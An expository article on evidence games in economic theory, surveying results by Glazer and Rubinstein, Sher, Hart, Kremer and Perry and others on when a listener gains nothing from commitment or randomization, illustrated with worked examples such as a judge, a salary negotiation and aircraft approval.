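# When a listener gains nothing from commitment or randomization: evidence games after Glazer and Rubinstein

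## The question, and the two-action result that started it

An evidence game is a model, in economic theory, of persuasion by proof. A speaker knows the facts and wants a particular decision. A listener makes the decision, knowing only how likely the various possible facts are. Employers are in this position when they hear job applicants, as are judges when they hear lawyers. The speaker's type is everything they privately know, including which evidence they hold. The evidence is hard, meaning that a speaker can withhold it but cannot fake it, so only some types can show it. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2019), in *Mechanisms with Evidence*, give the example of a house deed. Speakers who produce a deed in their own name prove that they own a house, but failing to produce one proves nothing, since owners can leave their deeds at home.

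There are two ways to play such a game. In one, the speaker shows some evidence, and the listener works out what it implies about the speaker's type and takes the action that then looks best. In the other, before seeing any evidence, the listener announces a binding rule that fixes the answer to each piece of evidence. The speaker, knowing the rule, shows whatever earns the best answer. The listener's power to bind themselves to such a rule is called commitment. The optimal rule is the one that gives the listener the highest expected payoff when the speaker responds in their own interest.

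Commitment can never hurt the listener, because a party with commitment can replicate whatever they would have done without it, as Hancart (2025) notes in *The (No) Value of Commitment*. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a general version for two-player games, in which the player who commits does at least as well as in equilibrium without commitment. Commitment usually helps. For example, a listener may need a binding promise of mild treatment to get a speaker to admit bad news. Without one, the listener has no reason to be mild once the news is out, and a speaker who foresees this keeps quiet.

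So it is a surprise to find settings where the optimal rule is credible, meaning that the listener would still want to follow it after seeing the evidence. A credible rule is also an equilibrium of the game without commitment, and when the optimal rule is credible, commitment is worth nothing. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025) dates the search for such settings to a 2004 paper by Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein. (Commitment by the speaker is a different subject, with its own literature.)

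A second question is whether the listener can gain by randomizing, so that the speaker cannot be sure what a given argument will achieve. A rule is deterministic if it assigns one definite action, rather than a lottery, to each piece of evidence. Whether the listener needs lotteries is separate from whether they need commitment, and in Glazer and Rubinstein's first model the two answers differ.

### The 2004 model: the listener checks one aspect

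*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) models a speaker whose type consists of two facts, or aspects, and a listener who accepts or rejects the speaker's request. The speaker wants acceptance whatever the type, while the listener wants to accept only when the request is justified and tries to minimize the probability of a mistake. The speaker first makes a claim, which may be false. The listener can then check at most one aspect before deciding, and may choose which one at random.

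In one of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a suspect's lawyer claims that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge has time to examine only one of them. Suppose each testimony takes one of three values, all nine pairs are equally likely, and release is justified when the two values differ. Under the best deterministic rule, the judge releases the suspect if the lawyer produces a testimony whose value is not 1. This rule wrongly frees the suspect when both testimonies are 2 or both are 3, so the probability of a mistake is 2/9. The judge can do better by asking the lawyer to state both testimonies, tossing a coin to pick a witness, and releasing the suspect if that witness's testimony matches the lawyer's claim. A lawyer whose witnesses disagree can tell the truth and always pass. A lawyer whose witnesses agree has to misstate one testimony, and the judge catches the lie half the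 time. The witnesses agree in three of the nine pairs, so the probability of a mistake is half of 3/9, or 1/6.

No rule can improve on 1/6, and the proof uses what Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. The principle concerns a justified type and two unjustified types, each of which shares one aspect with it. After the justified type's claim, the listener either wrongly refuses or accepts after a check that at least one of the unjustified types would also have passed. The mistake probabilities of the three types therefore add up to at least one. Applying the principle to the pairs (1,2), (1,3) and (2,3), each with the two matching pairs that can imitate it, shows that the expected number of mistakes across the nine types is at least 1.5.

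Random checking is sometimes strictly necessary, but Glazer and Rubinstein prove that in finite problems with two aspects the listener never needs more randomness than a fair coin. They also show that a deterministic rule with a threshold for each aspect is optimal when all types in a square are equally likely, higher values always favour the speaker, and the unjustified types form a closed convex set. For example, suppose the speaker wants to show that two scores, each uniform between 0 and 1, add up to at least 1. The listener should accept only if the speaker produces a single score of 2/3 or more. The listener then errs with probability 1/6, compared with 1/4 for checking one fixed score against a threshold of 1/2.

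The listener does not need commitment, because the optimal rule that Glazer and Rubinstein construct for these finite problems is credible. The judge example shows how this is possible even when the rule uses a coin toss. Suppose that lawyers whose witnesses agree spread their false claims evenly over the four claims that get exactly one testimony right. On hearing "1 and 3", the judge assigns probability 2/3 to the claim being true, 1/6 to both testimonies being 1, and 1/6 to both being 3. Examining either witness would expose one of the two possible lies, so the judge is indifferent about which to examine and willing to toss the coin. If the examination finds no lie, the claim is true with probability 4/5 and the judge wants to order release, as the rule requires.

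Glazer and Rubinstein are cautious about this result. A listener might stick to a rule for reasons outside the model, such as reputation, and their test of credibility is fairly weak. It requires a sequential equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs. In this model, that allows the listener to believe anything after a message that no speaker was expected to send.

### The 2006 model: the speaker chooses one statement

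The second model, from *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006), has no checking. Each type of speaker has a fixed set of statements it can make, so a statement proves that the speaker is one of the types able to make it. The speaker chooses exactly one statement, and the listener accepts or rejects. A rule gives the probability of acceptance after each statement. The payoffs are as before.

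In the 2006 model, the listener needs neither lotteries nor commitment. In every finite problem some optimal rule is deterministic, and every optimal rule is credible. Lotteries help in the 2004 model because the listener picks which evidence to request and can do so at random. Since the speaker can't predict the request, he makes a fuller claim than the listener can verify. In the 2006 model the speaker picks the evidence, so the listener can randomize only the final decision, which Glazer and Rubinstein report doesn't help in the earlier model either. Sher (2014), in *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, puts the two models in one framework and confirms that back-and-forth helps only if the listener's questions are unpredictable, since a speaker can answer a predictable question without waiting to hear it.

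A small example illustrates both results. An applicant has time to present only one of two references, x or y. With probability 0.4 the application is justified and the applicant has both. With probability 0.3 it is unjustified and the applicant has only x, and with probability 0.3 it is unjustified and the applicant has only y. If the listener never accepts, they err with probability 0.4. If they accept on either reference, every applicant is accepted and the error probability is 0.6. If they accept only when shown x, the justified applicant and the unjustified holder of x both show it and are accepted, so the error probability is 0.3.

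Could a lottery do better? Let the listener accept with probability p after x and q after y, and suppose p is at least as large as q (the opposite case is the mirror image). The justified applicant shows x, so the error is

0.4(1 − p) + 0.3p + 0.3q = 0.4 − 0.1p + 0.3q.

This is smallest at p = 1 and q = 0, where it equals 0.3.

The general argument works the same way. Suppose a rule accepts some statements with a probability strictly between zero and one. Let p be the lowest such probability, and consider the types whose best chance of acceptance is p. If these types are at least as likely to be justified as unjustified, the listener loses nothing by raising their chance to the next probability the rule uses, or to one if there is none. Otherwise, the listener loses nothing by lowering their chance to zero. Each step removes one lottery, and the listener repeats it until none remains.

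The rule "accept on x alone" is also credible. The justified applicant and the unjustified holder of x both show x, so the listener cannot tell them apart. This is called pooling. An applicant who shows x is justified with probability 0.4/(0.4 + 0.3), or 4/7, so the listener wants to accept. Only the unjustified holder of y shows y, so the listener wants to refuse that applicant.

If the optimal rule is credible, some equilibrium gives the listener the same payoff as commitment, but other equilibria can be worse. If the listener refuses everybody, for example, the justified applicant is indifferent between showing x and y and may show each with equal probability. Either reference then comes from a justified applicant with probability only 0.2/0.5, so refusing is the right response, and the listener is correct with probability 0.6 instead of 0.7. The gap can be much wider in other games. Hoefer,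 Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, show that the worst equilibrium can leave the listener with half the payoff of the optimal rule. They also show that a computer can find some equilibrium quickly, whereas finding the optimal rule, or even guaranteeing much more than half its value, is NP-hard. A listener without commitment may therefore have trouble reaching the equilibrium that matches the optimal rule.

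### Why the optimal rule is credible

In the x/y example the justified applicant strictly prefers x, which makes the rule easy to make credible. Credibility is harder to establish when the speaker is indifferent. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a television producer looking for a guest with strong views. The candidate is a hawk or a dove with probability 0.2 each, a pretender who can talk like either with probability 0.3, or an ignoramus who can only stay silent, also with probability 0.3. The best rule is to invite anyone who states a view, and it errs only on the pretender. But if every pretender talked like a dove, the producer would do better to turn away anyone who sounded like a dove. The rule remains credible if pretenders divide themselves between the two poses. With an even split, a candidate who talks like a dove really is a dove with probability 4/7. Glazer and Rubinstein call this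 a knife-edge condition, which is an overstatement because the producer is willing to follow the rule as long as the share of pretenders in each pose is between one third and two thirds.

Their proof shows that a suitable division always exists. Suppose more unjustified than justified speakers use a given accepted statement. Any unjustified speakers who could use another accepted statement would be accepted either way, so they can switch to statements where the justified outnumber the unjustified. If no amount of switching removes the imbalance, some group of accepted statements must have more unjustified than justified users overall, and those unjustified users must have no accepted statement outside the group. The listener could then lower the error by refusing the whole group, so the rule was not optimal. A similar argument covers refused statements.

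The switching is harmless because there are only two actions. All of a speaker's best responses to a rule give the same chance of acceptance, and for a given type, the listener's payoff also depends only on that chance. In 2006 Glazer and Rubinstein knew of no general principle behind their result. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman later found one. As Hancart describes it, commitment has no value if, at the optimal rule, the listener is indifferent among all the speaker's best responses. Both of Glazer and Rubinstein's models meet this condition.

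### What the limit on evidence does

The 0.3 error in the x/y example comes entirely from limiting applicants to one reference. If applicants could present both, the justified applicant would do so, nobody else could, and a listener who required both would never err. The assumption that speakers can present all their evidence at once is called normality. Like much of the literature, Ben-Porath and colleagues adopt it, and they state it formally as the requirement that each type can prove one event that summarizes everything it can prove.

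Glazer and Rubinstein point out that their 2004 model violates normality. Their 2006 results do not depend on normality. Some of the benefits of normality remain under a weaker condition that Sher calls foresight, which means that every justified type has one statement that is hardest for unjustified types to match. Under foresight, the listener gains nothing from random checking. The x/y example lacks foresight as well, because a different unjustified type can match each reference.

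### Two actions and no more

Glazer and Rubinstein warn that the commitment result fails once the listener has three actions, and they give a counterexample. The type is 1 with probability 0.4 and 2 with probability 0.6. Type 1 can show only signal 1, while type 2 can show either signal. The speaker always prefers action 1 to action 2 and action 2 to action 3. The listener gets 1 from action 1 or 2 if it matches the type, −1 if it doesn't, and 0 from action 3.

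Without lotteries, the best rule answers signal 2 with action 2 and signal 1 with action 3. Type 2 then reveals itself, and the listener's expected payoff is 0.6. But a listener who sees signal 1 under this rule knows that the type is 1 and would rather take action 1. Type 2 would foresee this and show signal 1 as well. Without commitment, the listener's expected payoff is therefore at most 0.2.

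Lotteries also help the listener here. If the speaker ranks action 2 exactly halfway between the others, the listener can answer signal 1 with an even lottery between actions 1 and 3. Type 2 is then indifferent between the two signals, so it is still willing to show signal 2, and the listener's expected payoff rises to 0.8. If type 2 showed signal 1 instead, the listener's payoff would drop to −0.1. With only two actions, the listener would be indifferent whenever the speaker was. Sher (2011) later showed in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion* that both results extend to more than two actions when the listener's payoff is a concave function of the speaker's.

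## Sher (2011): more than two actions when the listener's payoff is concave

Many decisions have more than two possible outcomes, such as an employer's choice of salary or a judge's choice of sentence length. Sher allows any number of actions and instead restricts preferences. Every type of speaker must have the same preferences over the actions, and for every type the listener's payoff must be a concave function of the speaker's payoff. Under these conditions, the listener gains nothing from commitment or randomization.

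Let u(a) be the speaker's payoff from action a. When the speaker's type is t, the listener's payoff is f<sub>t</sub>(u(a)), where each f<sub>t</sub> is concave. As the speaker's payoff rises in equal steps, each step adds no more to the listener's payoff than the step before. The functions can differ between types, so the listener may want to give one type as much as possible, another as little as possible, and a third something in between.

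The condition always holds with two actions, because the speaker's payoff then takes only two values and a straight line, which counts as concave, runs through any two points. Glazer and Rubinstein's 2006 results are therefore a special case. Their three-action counterexample violates the condition. For type 1, as the speaker's payoff rises from worst to best, the listener's payoff goes from 0 to −1 to 1, and a function that falls and then rises is not concave.

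Ben-Porath and colleagues point out that the condition also restricts preferences in a less obvious way. The action affects the listener only through the speaker's payoff, so the listener must be indifferent between two actions whenever the speaker is. The model therefore excludes an employer who cares which of two offices a new recruit joins when the recruit does not.

### Why lotteries do not help

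Suppose first that the actions form a continuum, such as all salaries between two limits. If a rule assigns a lottery to some evidence, the listener can replace the lottery with the sure action that gives the speaker the same expected payoff. The speaker's expected payoff from each piece of evidence is unchanged, so the speaker has no reason to behave differently. The listener does at least as well with every type, because the average of a concave function over a lottery is at most its value at the lottery's mean (Jensen's inequality).

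With finitely many actions, there may be no single action that gives the speaker the same expected payoff as a lottery. If the speaker's possible payoffs are 0, 1 and 2, for example, no action gives 1.5. But the listener can replace any lottery that gives the speaker an expected payoff of 1.5 with an even lottery over the actions that give 1 and 2, and concavity again ensures that the listener's expected payoff does not fall. For lotteries over two neighbouring actions, the listener's expected payoff from each type is linear in the speaker's expected payoff, so the listener can remove the lotteries one by one, as in the two-action model.

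### Why commitment does not help

Hancart's general theorem gives a short proof of the other half of the result. A rule can be described by the speaker's payoff from the answer to each piece of evidence. The theorem requires the listener's payoff to be concave in these numbers when the speaker's behaviour is held fixed, which follows directly from Sher's condition. It also requires the listener to be indifferent among a type's best responses. This holds in Sher's model because those responses are equally good for the speaker and hence for the listener.

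The proof begins by considering small changes to the optimal rule. If the change is small enough, the speaker's new best responses are all among the old ones. A fixed-point theorem then shows that the types can divide themselves among their best responses so that no small change to the rule would benefit the listener. In the television producer example, this means the pretenders divide in suitable proportions between hawkish and dovish poses.

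Since the listener's payoff is concave, any gain from moving to a distant rule would imply a gain from moving a small part of the way there. The choice of division has already excluded such small gains, so the optimal rule is a best response to the speaker's behaviour. With finitely many actions, the listener can use the deterministic rule from the previous argument, so a single rule needs neither lotteries nor commitment.

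The listener also needs a reason for their answer to evidence that nobody shows. Among the types that hold such evidence, at least one of those that fare worst under the rule is a type the listener would not want to treat better. Otherwise, a slightly more generous answer to this evidence would improve the rule, but the rule is already optimal. Attributing the evidence to that type justifies an answer that tempts nobody to show it. None of these steps requires normality.

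### What goes wrong without concavity

Suppose the listener has three actions, 0, 1 and 2, and the speaker's payoff equals the action's number. The speaker is equally likely to be type S or type E. Type S has no evidence and can only stay silent. Type E can either prove that it is E or stay silent. The listener's payoffs are as follows, with two versions for E.

| Action | Type S | Type E, not concave | Type E, concave |
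|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

In the version that is not concave, the listener's best deterministic rule is to take action 1 after silence and action 2 after proof. E shows its proof, and the listener's expected payoff is (1 + 0.9)/2, or 0.95. If a deterministic rule assigns any other action to silence, the listener gets 0 from S and at most 1 from E, for an average of at most 0.5. If it assigns action 1 to silence but an action below 2 to proof, E ends up with action 1 and the listener loses 3.

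A lottery does slightly better. If the listener responds to proof with an even lottery over actions 0 and 2, E expects 1 whether or not E shows the proof, and so is willing to show it. The listener then averages 0.95 from E and 1 from S, or 0.975 overall. No rule can beat this. E can always stay silent, so E must expect at least as much as S. If S expects x, where x is at most 1, the listener gets at most x from S and at most 1 − 0.05x from E. The average is highest at x = 1. Giving S more than 1 lowers the listener's payoff from both types.

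Without commitment, the listener gets only 0.5. A listener who sees proof knows the type is E and takes action 0, so E would show its proof only if silence also led to action 0. If E always stays silent, the listener's expected payoffs from actions 0, 1 and 2 are 0.5, −1 and 0.45, so the listener again chooses 0. Both types therefore get action 0 in every equilibrium.

Both parts of the argument for credibility fail in this example. Under the deterministic rule, a listener who has seen proof would lose by moving from action 2 to action 1 but gain by moving to action 0. Concavity rules out this pattern. Under the lottery rule, E is indifferent between proof and silence, but the listener gets 0.95 from E in one case and −3 in the other.

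With the concave payoffs for E, the listener would still answer proof with action 0, so E stays silent. When both types are silent, the listener expects 0.5 from action 0, 0.98 from action 1 and 0.45 from action 2, so it chooses action 1. This payoff of 0.98 is also the most the listener could get with commitment. If S expects x, where x is at most 1, the listener gets at most x from S and 1 − 0.04x from E, and the average again peaks at x = 1. Rewarding E's proof with the even lottery would reduce the listener's payoff to 0.975, because the lottery yields 0.95 from E, while action 1 yields 0.96.

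### Which decisions fit

Concavity excludes a listener who would rather gamble between two extremes than take a middle action that gives the speaker the same expected payoff, such as a listener who likes both extremes better than the middle. The condition often holds when the listener sets a salary or a grade, because each type has a level that the listener considers right. The listener's loss then grows at an increasing rate as the decision moves away from that level. For example, the condition holds if the speaker's payoff is the salary itself and the listener's loss is the squared distance from the right salary.

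The condition fails when an intermediate action is the worst one for the listener. A contractor may want as much money as possible for a bridge, while the city would rather pay for the whole bridge or none of it than for half. *A Principal-Agent Relationship with No Advantage to Commitment* (Vohra, Espinosa and Ray, 2021) gives a hiring example in which this happens when the applicant is a generalist. A firm can offer an applicant a specialist's job, a generalist's job or nothing. A specialist gets 2, 1 and 0 from these respectively, and the firm gets the same. A generalist gets 1, 2 and 0, while the firm gets −1, −0.5 and 0 (using one of the values the example allows for the firm's loss).

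If the two types are equally likely, the firm without commitment offers everyone the specialist's job and expects 0.5. If it can commit to giving each applicant the job that suits them, it expects 0.75. If it answers the claim "generalist" with an even lottery between the generalist's job and no job, generalists are still willing to tell the truth, and the firm expects 0.875. As in the S/E example, the problem is that the generalist is indifferent between the lottery and the specialist's job, but the firm is not. The example is not a direct test of Sher's theorem, since the two types rank the jobs differently and show no evidence.

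Whether a decision problem meets Sher's condition also depends on the speaker's attitude to risk, because the listener's payoff must be concave in the speaker's payoff, not in money. Suppose the speaker's payoff is the square root of the salary, and the listener's is minus the squared difference between the salary and 4, the salary the listener thinks is right. Salaries of 0, 1 and 4 then give the speaker 0, 1 and 2, and the listener −16, −9 and 0. The speaker is indifferent between a sure salary of 1 and an even lottery over 0 and 4, but the listener gets −9 from the sure salary and −8 from the lottery. The listener's payoff is therefore not concave in the speaker's payoff, although it is concave in money.

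Commitment may still have no value when the listener's payoff is not concave, because concavity is only a sufficient condition. Ben-Porath and colleagues note that Hart, Kremer and Perry weakened the condition to single-peakedness for a listener who cannot randomize.

### Back-and-forth communication

In *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, Sher returns to a listener who can only accept or refuse, but allows a conversation. The speaker first claims to be some type. The listener either refuses at once or asks for one piece of evidence that the claimed type would have, possibly choosing it at random. The listener accepts if the speaker produces that evidence and refuses otherwise. Sher proves that a longer or more complicated conversation would not help the listener any further, as long as the speaker can present evidence only once.

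Glazer and Rubinstein (2004) showed that the optimal rule for a conversation is credible when there are two aspects. Sher extends this result to every finite problem of this kind, whatever evidence the types hold. In the equilibrium Sher constructs, justified speakers tell the truth and unjustified speakers randomize over lies.

One of Sher's examples has three facts, each equal to 0 or 1, with all eight combinations equally likely. The listener wants to accept when the number of 1s is even, and the speaker can show only one fact. Without a conversation, the best rule is to accept anyone who shows a 0. Three of the four unjustified types can do so, so the error probability is 3/8. With a conversation, the listener asks for a claim about all three facts and then checks one at random. Unjustified speakers must misstate at least one fact, and they do best to misstate only one. The listener then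 catches them with probability 1/3, so the error probability falls to 4/8 × 2/3, or 1/3.

This rule is credible for the same reason as the coin toss in the judge example. If unjustified speakers split evenly among the three claims that get only one fact wrong, the listener is willing to check any of the facts, and a claim that passes the check is true with probability 3/5.

Sher needed a new method of proof because Glazer and Rubinstein's L-principle is too weak for such cases. In the three-fact example, it implies only that the error probability is at least 1/4, a bound that no rule achieves. Sher instead writes the listener's problem as a linear program. For each justified type x and unjustified type y, one constraint requires y's chance of acceptance to be at least what y could get by claiming to be x. The solution of the dual program assigns a weight to each constraint, and these weights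 determine how often y pretends to be x in equilibrium. A computer can solve both programs quickly. The best rule without a conversation is harder to find because the program must also require that the listener's questions not be random.

In these conversations the listener may gain from randomization but never from commitment. Kamenica and Lin (2025), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, study commitment by the speaker, who decides before learning the facts how messages will depend on them. They find that, with finitely many states and actions and for all but a negligible set of preferences, the speaker gains from commitment exactly when a committed speaker gains from randomizing. In one example, a prosecutor faces a judge who thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty. Without commitment, the prosecutor wins no convictions. By committing to a test that flags every guilty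 defendant and three in seven innocent ones, the prosecutor wins a conviction 60% of the time.

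## Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017): rewards on a scale and evidence that can be withheld

Under Sher's conditions, some equilibrium matches the optimal rule, but others may be worse, and the theorem gives no reason to expect the one that matches. Hart, Kremer and Perry (2017), in *Evidence Games*, give a reason to expect it. They also relax the concavity condition, but they assume more about the evidence and leave lotteries out of the main theorem.

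### The model and the theorem

The listener chooses a reward, which can be any real number, and every type of speaker wants it as high as possible. The listener's payoff from each type is a differentiable function of the reward. Single-peakedness requires that, for every belief about the type, the listener's expected payoff rises up to one ideal reward and falls after it. A type's value is the ideal reward when the listener knows the type. If the listener's loss is the squared distance between the reward and the value, the ideal reward for a group of types is their average value.

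Strictly concave payoffs with a peak satisfy this condition, and so do some payoffs that are not concave. A single peak in the payoff from each type is not enough. Suppose rewards of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 give the listener 0, 3, 4, 7 and 8 from one type, and 8, 7, 4, 3 and 0 from another. If the types are equally likely, the listener's expected payoffs are 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4, which have two peaks. The speaker's attitude to risk no longer matters, because without lotteries only the speaker's ranking of the rewards counts.

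Evidence enters the model through a relation between types. One type can pretend to be another if it has at least the same evidence. The relation is reflexive because every type can show everything it has, which restates the normality assumption. It is also transitive, so if A can pretend to be B and B can pretend to be C, then A can pretend to be C. A type with more evidence may be more or less valuable, since the extra evidence may be good or bad.

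A truth-leaning equilibrium meets two further conditions. A speaker who cannot gain by hiding evidence shows all of it. If the listener sees evidence that no speaker was expected to show, they believe it comes from the type that has exactly that evidence.

Hart, Kremer and Perry prove that each type's reward is the same in every truth-leaning equilibrium and under every optimal rule. The listener therefore gains nothing from commitment as long as play is truth-leaning.

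### The professor and the dean

In the working-paper version of *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2015) illustrate the theorem with a professor who negotiates a salary with a dean. The dean wants the salary to match the professor's value, and the dean's loss is the squared difference between the two. The professor has bad news, such as a rejected paper, with probability 25% and is then worth 30, has no evidence with probability 50% and is worth 60, or has good news with probability 25% and is worth 90.

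Without commitment, a professor with good news shows it and earns 90, while one with bad news hides it. When a professor shows nothing, the dean pays the average value of the two silent types, (0.5 × 60 + 0.25 × 30)/0.75, or 50. The expected loss is 0.5 × 10² + 0.25 × 20² = 150.

The dean cannot do better by promising to pay for bad news. The professor will reveal bad news only if it earns at least as much as silence. But the type with bad news is worth 30 and the type without evidence is worth 60, so the dean would like to pay the first type less. If bad news earns more than silence, the dean can always reduce the expected loss by narrowing the gap. For example, paying 55 for bad news and 50 for silence raises the expected loss from 150 to 206.25. The best rule therefore pays both types the same, and the best common salary is 50, as in the equilibrium.

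Hart and colleagues apply this reasoning to the right to remain silent. Some legal systems forbid a court to hold a defendant's silence against them, which commits the court to ignoring what silence reveals. In the salary example, a dean who had to treat silence as proof of having no evidence would pay 60 for it, and the expected loss would rise to 225. Hart and colleagues conclude that courts should be allowed to draw adverse inferences from silence. This conclusion follows if the only aim is to match the verdict to the facts, but a right to silence may have other purposes, such as protecting suspects from pressure to confess.

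### The general proof

The proof extends the comparison between silence and bad news to any number of types. It starts from a truth-leaning equilibrium in which some type, called the pretender, shows the evidence of another, called the model.

1. The model shows all its evidence. By transitivity, the pretender can show anything the model can. If the model had a better option than showing everything, the pretender would take that option too.
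2. The pretender earns more than its value. If any other type showed the pretender's full evidence, that evidence would also be a best choice for the pretender, who would then show it. So nobody shows it, and the listener would take it at face value and pay the pretender's value. Since an indifferent speaker shows everything, the pretender must earn strictly more by pretending.
3. The model is worth more than it earns. The listener pays the ideal reward for the group of types that show the model's evidence. By single-peakedness, this reward lies between the lowest and highest values in the group. Every pretender is worth less than the reward, so the model must be worth more.
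4. No rule gains by separating the group. A committed listener must pay each pretender at least as much as the model. Suppose the rule pays the model less than the group's ideal reward. Any pretender paid more than the model is best paid its own value, which is below the group's ideal. The ideal reward for the remaining types is then at least as high as the group's, so the listener gains by paying them more. If the rule pays the model at least the group's ideal reward, the best choice for every pretender is the same payment as the model's. The best common payment is the group's ideal reward.
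5. The equilibrium divides all types into such groups, and the listener could not do better in any of them. The listener therefore cannot do better overall, even before considering the temptation to move from one group to another.

Sometimes a type has to split between groups, as the pretender does in the television example. Suppose three equally likely types are worth 0, 2 and 3, and the type worth 0 can pretend to be either of the others. In equilibrium it imitates the type worth 2 with probability 1/5 and the type worth 3 with probability 4/5. The listener then gives a reward of 5/3 for either kind of evidence.

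To prove that a truth-leaning equilibrium exists, Hart and colleagues give the speaker a small bonus for showing everything and require every type to do so with at least a small probability. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that this modified game has an equilibrium. As the bonus and the probability shrink to zero, the equilibria approach a limit that is truth-leaning after at most a minor adjustment.

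### Why some equilibria have to be excluded

In the salary example, no reasonable equilibrium has every professor staying silent and earning 60. Only one type can show good news, so the dean would have to pay 90 for it, and that type would show it. Universal silence is harder to dismiss if the type with good news is split in two. With probability 20% the professor has only good news and is worth 102, and with probability 5% the professor has both good and bad news and is worth 42. The two types are still worth 90 on average.

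Now the dean can suspect that a professor who shows good news is hiding bad news as well. If the dean is sure of this, good news earns only 42, so everybody stays silent and earns 60. The expected loss is 594, compared with 294 when both types with good news show it and earn 90. Hart and colleagues report that the silent equilibrium passes the standard tests that rule out unreasonable beliefs. It is not truth-leaning, because a dean who took the unexpected good news at face value would pay 102 rather than 42.

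Hart and colleagues defend this way of choosing an equilibrium by arguing that people need a reason not to tell the whole truth, and that evidence sometimes comes out by accident, as when somebody attaches a document by mistake. Gieczewski and Titova (2026), in *Coalition-Proof Disclosure*, offer a different defence. They ask whether a group of types could announce a joint plan that only they are able and willing to follow, and that would benefit all of them if the listener understood it correctly. For example, in the silent equilibrium, the two types with good news could announce that they will both show it. The dean would then pay 90, and both would gain. Gieczewski and Titova prove that, in Hart and colleagues' setting, no such plan can upset a truth-leaning outcome.

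Outside that setting, the same test can rule out the equilibrium that is best for the listener. In one of Gieczewski and Titova's examples, an incumbent politician knows which of two challengers suits the times, and can prove it or stay silent. The voter gets 1 from the right challenger, 0 from the wrong one and 0.9 from the incumbent. In equilibrium, the voter can learn the truth only by treating silence as a strong sign that one particular challenger is right. But both types of incumbent want to be re-elected, and both would gain if both stayed silent, because the voter would then re-elect the incumbent and get 0.9 instead of 1.

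### Random rewards

Single-peakedness does not make lotteries useless. Suppose the speaker has no evidence with probability 0.45 and bad news with probability 0.55. Rewards range from 0 to 2, and the listener's payoffs follow straight lines between these values:

| Reward | Type without evidence | Type with bad news |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | −3 |

Apart from ties, the listener's expected payoff has a single peak for every belief, and rounding off the corners would remove the ties. The best deterministic rule gives both types a reward of 1, and the listener's expected payoff is 0.25. But the listener can raise this to 0.525 by giving 1 for silence and either 0 or 2, with equal probability, for bad news. The speaker is still willing to reveal bad news under this rule. The rule requires commitment, because a listener who has seen bad news would rather give 0.

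Hart and colleagues rule out such cases by requiring that, for each average reward, one lottery (or sure reward) is best for the listener whatever the speaker's type. Results like those of the main theorem then extend to lotteries. The condition holds when there are only two actions, because each average reward then corresponds to a single lottery. It also holds if the listener's payoffs are all concave, as in Sher's model, or all convex, in which case lotteries over the extremes are best. The example in the table fails the condition because the listener does better with a sure reward of 1 than with the even lottery when the speaker has no evidence, but worse when the speaker has bad news.

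### Which conditions the result needs

Hart and colleagues show that the theorem fails if any one of seven conditions is dropped. In five of their counterexamples, some equilibrium still matches the optimal rule, but the link between truth-leaning and that equilibrium no longer holds.

| Condition dropped | What happens in the counterexample | Does commitment help there? |
|---|---|---|
| Every type can show everything it has | Some truth-leaning equilibria are worse than the optimal rule | No |
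| "Can pretend to be" is transitive | No truth-leaning equilibrium exists | No |
| An indifferent speaker shows everything | A worse equilibrium survives | No |
| The listener takes unexpected evidence at face value | A worse equilibrium survives | No |
| The listener's payoff is differentiable | No truth-leaning equilibrium exists | No |
| All types have the same preferences | Equilibrium is worse than the optimal rule | Yes |
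| The listener's payoff is single-peaked for every belief | Every equilibrium is worse than the optimal rule | Yes |

In a variant of the salary example, the speaker's types want different things. The professor is equally likely to have no evidence and be worth 60 or to have bad news and be worth 30. The type without evidence wants as much money as possible, but the type with bad news wants a salary as close as possible to 50, perhaps because a higher one brings unwelcome duties. Without commitment, the dean pays both types 45, and the expected loss is 15², or 225.

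With commitment, the dean can deter silence by overpaying for it. If bad news earns 30 and silence earns 70, the type with bad news is willing to reveal it, because both salaries are 20 away from 50, and the expected loss falls to 50. Hart and colleagues describe 70 as the optimal salary for silence, but paying 35 for bad news and 65 for silence reduces the loss further, to 25. Neither rule is credible, because a dean who hears nothing knows that the professor is worth 60 and so wants to pay 60. At that salary, the type with bad news would stay silent too.

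In the counterexample without single-peakedness, there are two equally likely types and the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2. These rewards give the listener −3, 0 and −2, respectively, when the type has evidence, and 2, 0 and 3 when it doesn't. Without evidence, both extremes are therefore better for the listener than the middle. The optimal rule gives a reward of 0 for silence and 1 for evidence, so the listener's average payoff is 1. Without commitment, the listener would rather answer silence with 2. The type with evidence then hides the evidence, and the listener's average payoff falls to 0.5.

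### When the listener has only a few actions

Many listeners cannot choose from a continuous scale. In an example from Jiang (2020), *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games*, a manufacturer asks the US Federal Aviation Administration to approve an aircraft design. The design is equally likely to be good or bad. If it is bad, the manufacturer has evidence of a fault with probability 2/3, which it can show or hide. Otherwise the manufacturer has no evidence. The agency gets 1 from approving a good design, −2 from approving a bad one and 0 from rejecting either, so it approves only if the design is good with probability at least 2/3.

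This game has no truth-leaning equilibrium. If manufacturers always revealed faults, a silent manufacturer's design would be good with probability 3/4, so the agency would approve it and manufacturers would start hiding faults. If they always hid faults, the probability would be only 1/2 and the agency would reject every design. The agency rejects every design in every equilibrium. But a manufacturer facing certain rejection gains nothing by hiding a fault, so truth-leaning requires it to reveal the fault, and the agency would then want to approve a silent manufacturer's design.

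The rule for selecting an equilibrium fails here, but commitment still has no value. Any rule that approves silent manufacturers with some probability must approve those with evidence of a fault at least as often, since they can also stay silent. The agency then loses more from bad designs than it gains from good ones, so no rule gives it more than 0. It can get 0 without commitment by rejecting everything, in line with Glazer and Rubinstein's result for two actions.

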